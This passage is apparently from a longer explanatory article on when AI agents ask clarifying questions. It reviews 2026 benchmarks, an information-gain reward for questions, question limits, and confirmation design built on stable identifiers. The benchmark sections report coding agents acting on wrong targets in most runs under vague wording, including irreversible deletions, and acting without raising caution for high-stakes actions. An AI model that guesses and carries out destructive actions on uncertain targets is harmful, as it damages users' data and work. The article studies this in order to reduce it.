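A related method did worse in customer-service tests in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026). With the same limit on questions, agents that used it earned 4.6 fewer points for the same demand on the user's attention than agents that chose their own questions. The method estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the action, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they do show that even a sound formula needs accurate estimates, which language models may not supply.

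### How often agents ask

An agent that followed the rule would ask more often when a mistake could do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found little sign of this. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of code, and varied only the wording of the instruction. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording suggested that a mistake would do little damage, and in 64.0% when it suggested that a mistake would spread and be irreversible. When the instruction fully identified the target, the agents acted on a wrong one in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", this rose to 75.1%.

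The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, and stronger models may be more careful. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more often when a missing detail was critical to the outcome and less often when the prompt described the user as a busy executive. So at least one model took both parts of the rule into account, though its prompt spelled out how disruptive an interruption would be.

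*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer agents ask questions when different parts of a request are unclear. Each of its 48 tasks has a complete version and six versions that leave something ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent asked at least one question.

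| What the request left unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| The context, such as which file or source to use | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| The constraints, such as which data are off-limits | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Of these, ambiguous context is the most similar to an unclear target. Agents succeeded in 27.8% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 76.5% when the request was complete. They also used about 181,000 tokens per run rather than 107,000, perhaps because they compared possible sources instead of asking which to use.

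When the constraints were missing, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke an unstated rule every time. Scoring agents against rules they never received is harsh, so this result is better evidence of what users need to write down than of how careful the agents were. It also shows a limit of asking, because an agent has no reason to ask about a rule if nothing suggests that one exists.

The harness strongly affected how often agents asked. They asked in 26.6% of the unclear runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw. Ji and colleagues found a similar gap with Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. A developer who wants an agent to ask more often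 could therefore try adding such a tool before changing the model.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task. This raised the estimated success rate with ambiguous context from 27.8% to 34.4%. The gain was modest because the agents had asked questions in only 13.2% of the failures that complete information could have fixed.

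Phone agents were even less likely to ask. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 240 tasks at four levels of clarity, from step-by-step directions for ordering a particular McDonald's meal to "Order a hamburger meal". A simulated user held the missing details and revealed them if asked. The four agents that could ask questions recovered, on average, between 2.4% and 17.7% of the missing details by asking. Most of their questions were reasonable, so *AmbiBench* calls them "polite but lazy". These agents used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B.

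The researchers then reran the incomplete tasks on which one agent had succeeded, this time without letting it ask questions. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. This drop overstates how much asking helps in daily life, because the researchers had deliberately made the right choice differ from the app's default. For example, if the default drink was Coke, the user wanted Coke Zero. Real users often want the default, and then guessing it does no harm. Rerunning only earlier successes also exaggerates the drop, since some might have failed on a second attempt even with questions allowed.

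### Choosing the question

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. During training, they knew the user's true goal *G* and rewarded a question *Q* by how much its answer *A* raised the probability that the model gave to that goal:

reward = (1/*L*) [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)]

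Here *x* is the conversation so far and *L* is the length of the goal in tokens. Suppose the goal is a single token meaning "Alex Chen". If an answer raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.95, the reward is log(0.95/0.50), or about 0.64. Staying silent earns zero, and so does asking "Shall I go ahead?" if the answer leaves the probability at 0.50. A distracting exchange can lower the probability and earn a negative reward, so training discourages questions that lead to one.

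The simulated user had to withhold the goal when a question was vague. Otherwise, the model would earn the reward without learning to ask good questions.

Across five agents, the trained questioner raised the average success rate on airline and shop tasks from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size averaged 2.6 questions and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The test was small, and the average gain per agent amounts to fewer than three of the 50 airline tasks and fewer than two of the 115 shop tasks. However, all five agents improved on both sets.

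When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell. Unclear requests weren't the main problem for at least one agent, Qwen3-8B. Telling it the whole goal at the start raised its success rate only from 15.4% to 18.0%.

A reward for information doesn't measure the harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has the wrong Alex, which would take 60 minutes to fix, and a 40% chance that it has the wrong version of the launch plan, which would take 5 minutes. Asking about the version removes more uncertainty (0.97 bits of entropy, compared with 0.88), but asking about Alex avoids a larger expected loss (18 minutes, compared with 2). If Priya will answer only one question, the agent should ask about Alex.

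A question can also waste attention by being unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues score a question highly only if all four of these hold:

- The answer isn't already in the conversation.
- The agent can't look it up.
- The task depends on it.
- The user can supply it.

Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained equal numbers of questions and judged which was more tiring. When they picked one, 75% of the time it was the conversation that scored higher on a measure of how much attention the questions demand. The score rises when questions are hard to read or not worth asking, and nearly all of its agreement with the annotators came from whether the questions were worth asking. The number of words in the questions made little difference.

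Sun and colleagues add two faults to avoid, offering no options and asking permission for trivial steps such as pressing a button.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, limiting agents to between one and three questions per task cut the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward. But much of that reward didn't depend on asking, and the limits kept only 49% to 80% of what the questions had added. Models also differed in how well they asked. On telephone-support tasks without a limit, GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7 questions.

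A limit on how many questions an agent can ask shouldn't cover confirming a deletion or a payment. In these tests, confirmations that company policy required didn't count towards the limit. If they had, an agent could have used up its questions on minor details and then guessed about the step that mattered most.

### Names, identifiers and confirmations

Users can prevent some of these questions by naming the target. "Email Alex Chen on the launch team" takes Priya a few seconds longer to write than "email Alex", but the agent doesn't have to ask which Alex she means unless the team has two Alex Chens. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, stating the target clearly helped more than stating the action clearly. Huang and colleagues recommend stating first what the agent may not do, then the desired result, then the exact files, records or versions. They based this order on their findings but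 didn't test whether it helps.

Two people can share a full name, and file names change, so the agent should pass a stable identifier to the tool. Once it has chosen ticket 318, it should keep using that number instead of searching for "Lena's ticket" again at each step. If another agent takes over the job, it should receive the identifier in a separate field, like the role descriptions that kept negotiating agents from echoing each other. An identifier keeps the agent from switching to another record later, but doesn't show that it chose the right one.

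A person can catch a wrong choice only if the confirmation reveals it. Suppose the agent has picked the wrong Lena.

| Confirmation | What Priya can notice |
|---|---|
| "Shall I go ahead?" | Nothing |
| "Shall I close Lena's ticket?" | Nothing, because it repeats her own words |
| "Shall I close ticket 318?" | The mistake, if she knows the number |
| "Shall I close ticket 318, 'Invoice shows wrong total', opened by Lena Novak on 3 June?" | The wrong customer and the wrong fault |

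The harness should fill in these details from the record that the tool call will change, not from the agent's description of its plan. The confirmation will then also reveal when the agent chose the right ticket but put another number in the call. If the target changes after Priya approves, the harness should ask again.

Even a detailed confirmation helps only if Priya reads it. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, though most of those actions may have been fine. If *r* is the chance of noticing a wrong target, the expected saving falls from *pH* to *prH*. Suppose there is a 5% chance of error, a 50% chance that Priya notices it, and the confirmation takes one minute. When the agent is about to delete the only copy of a file, confirming saves an expected 15 minutes. When there is a backup, it saves only 15 seconds, less than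 the time it takes, so the agent should act without asking.

When two candidates are almost equally likely, asking Priya to choose between them is probably safer than proposing one for approval, because she can't approve the wrong one with a reflexive "yes". In a group chat, the agent should start the question with her name so that it's clear whom "you" refers to. If one of the two Lenas is in the chat, it should ask Priya privately.
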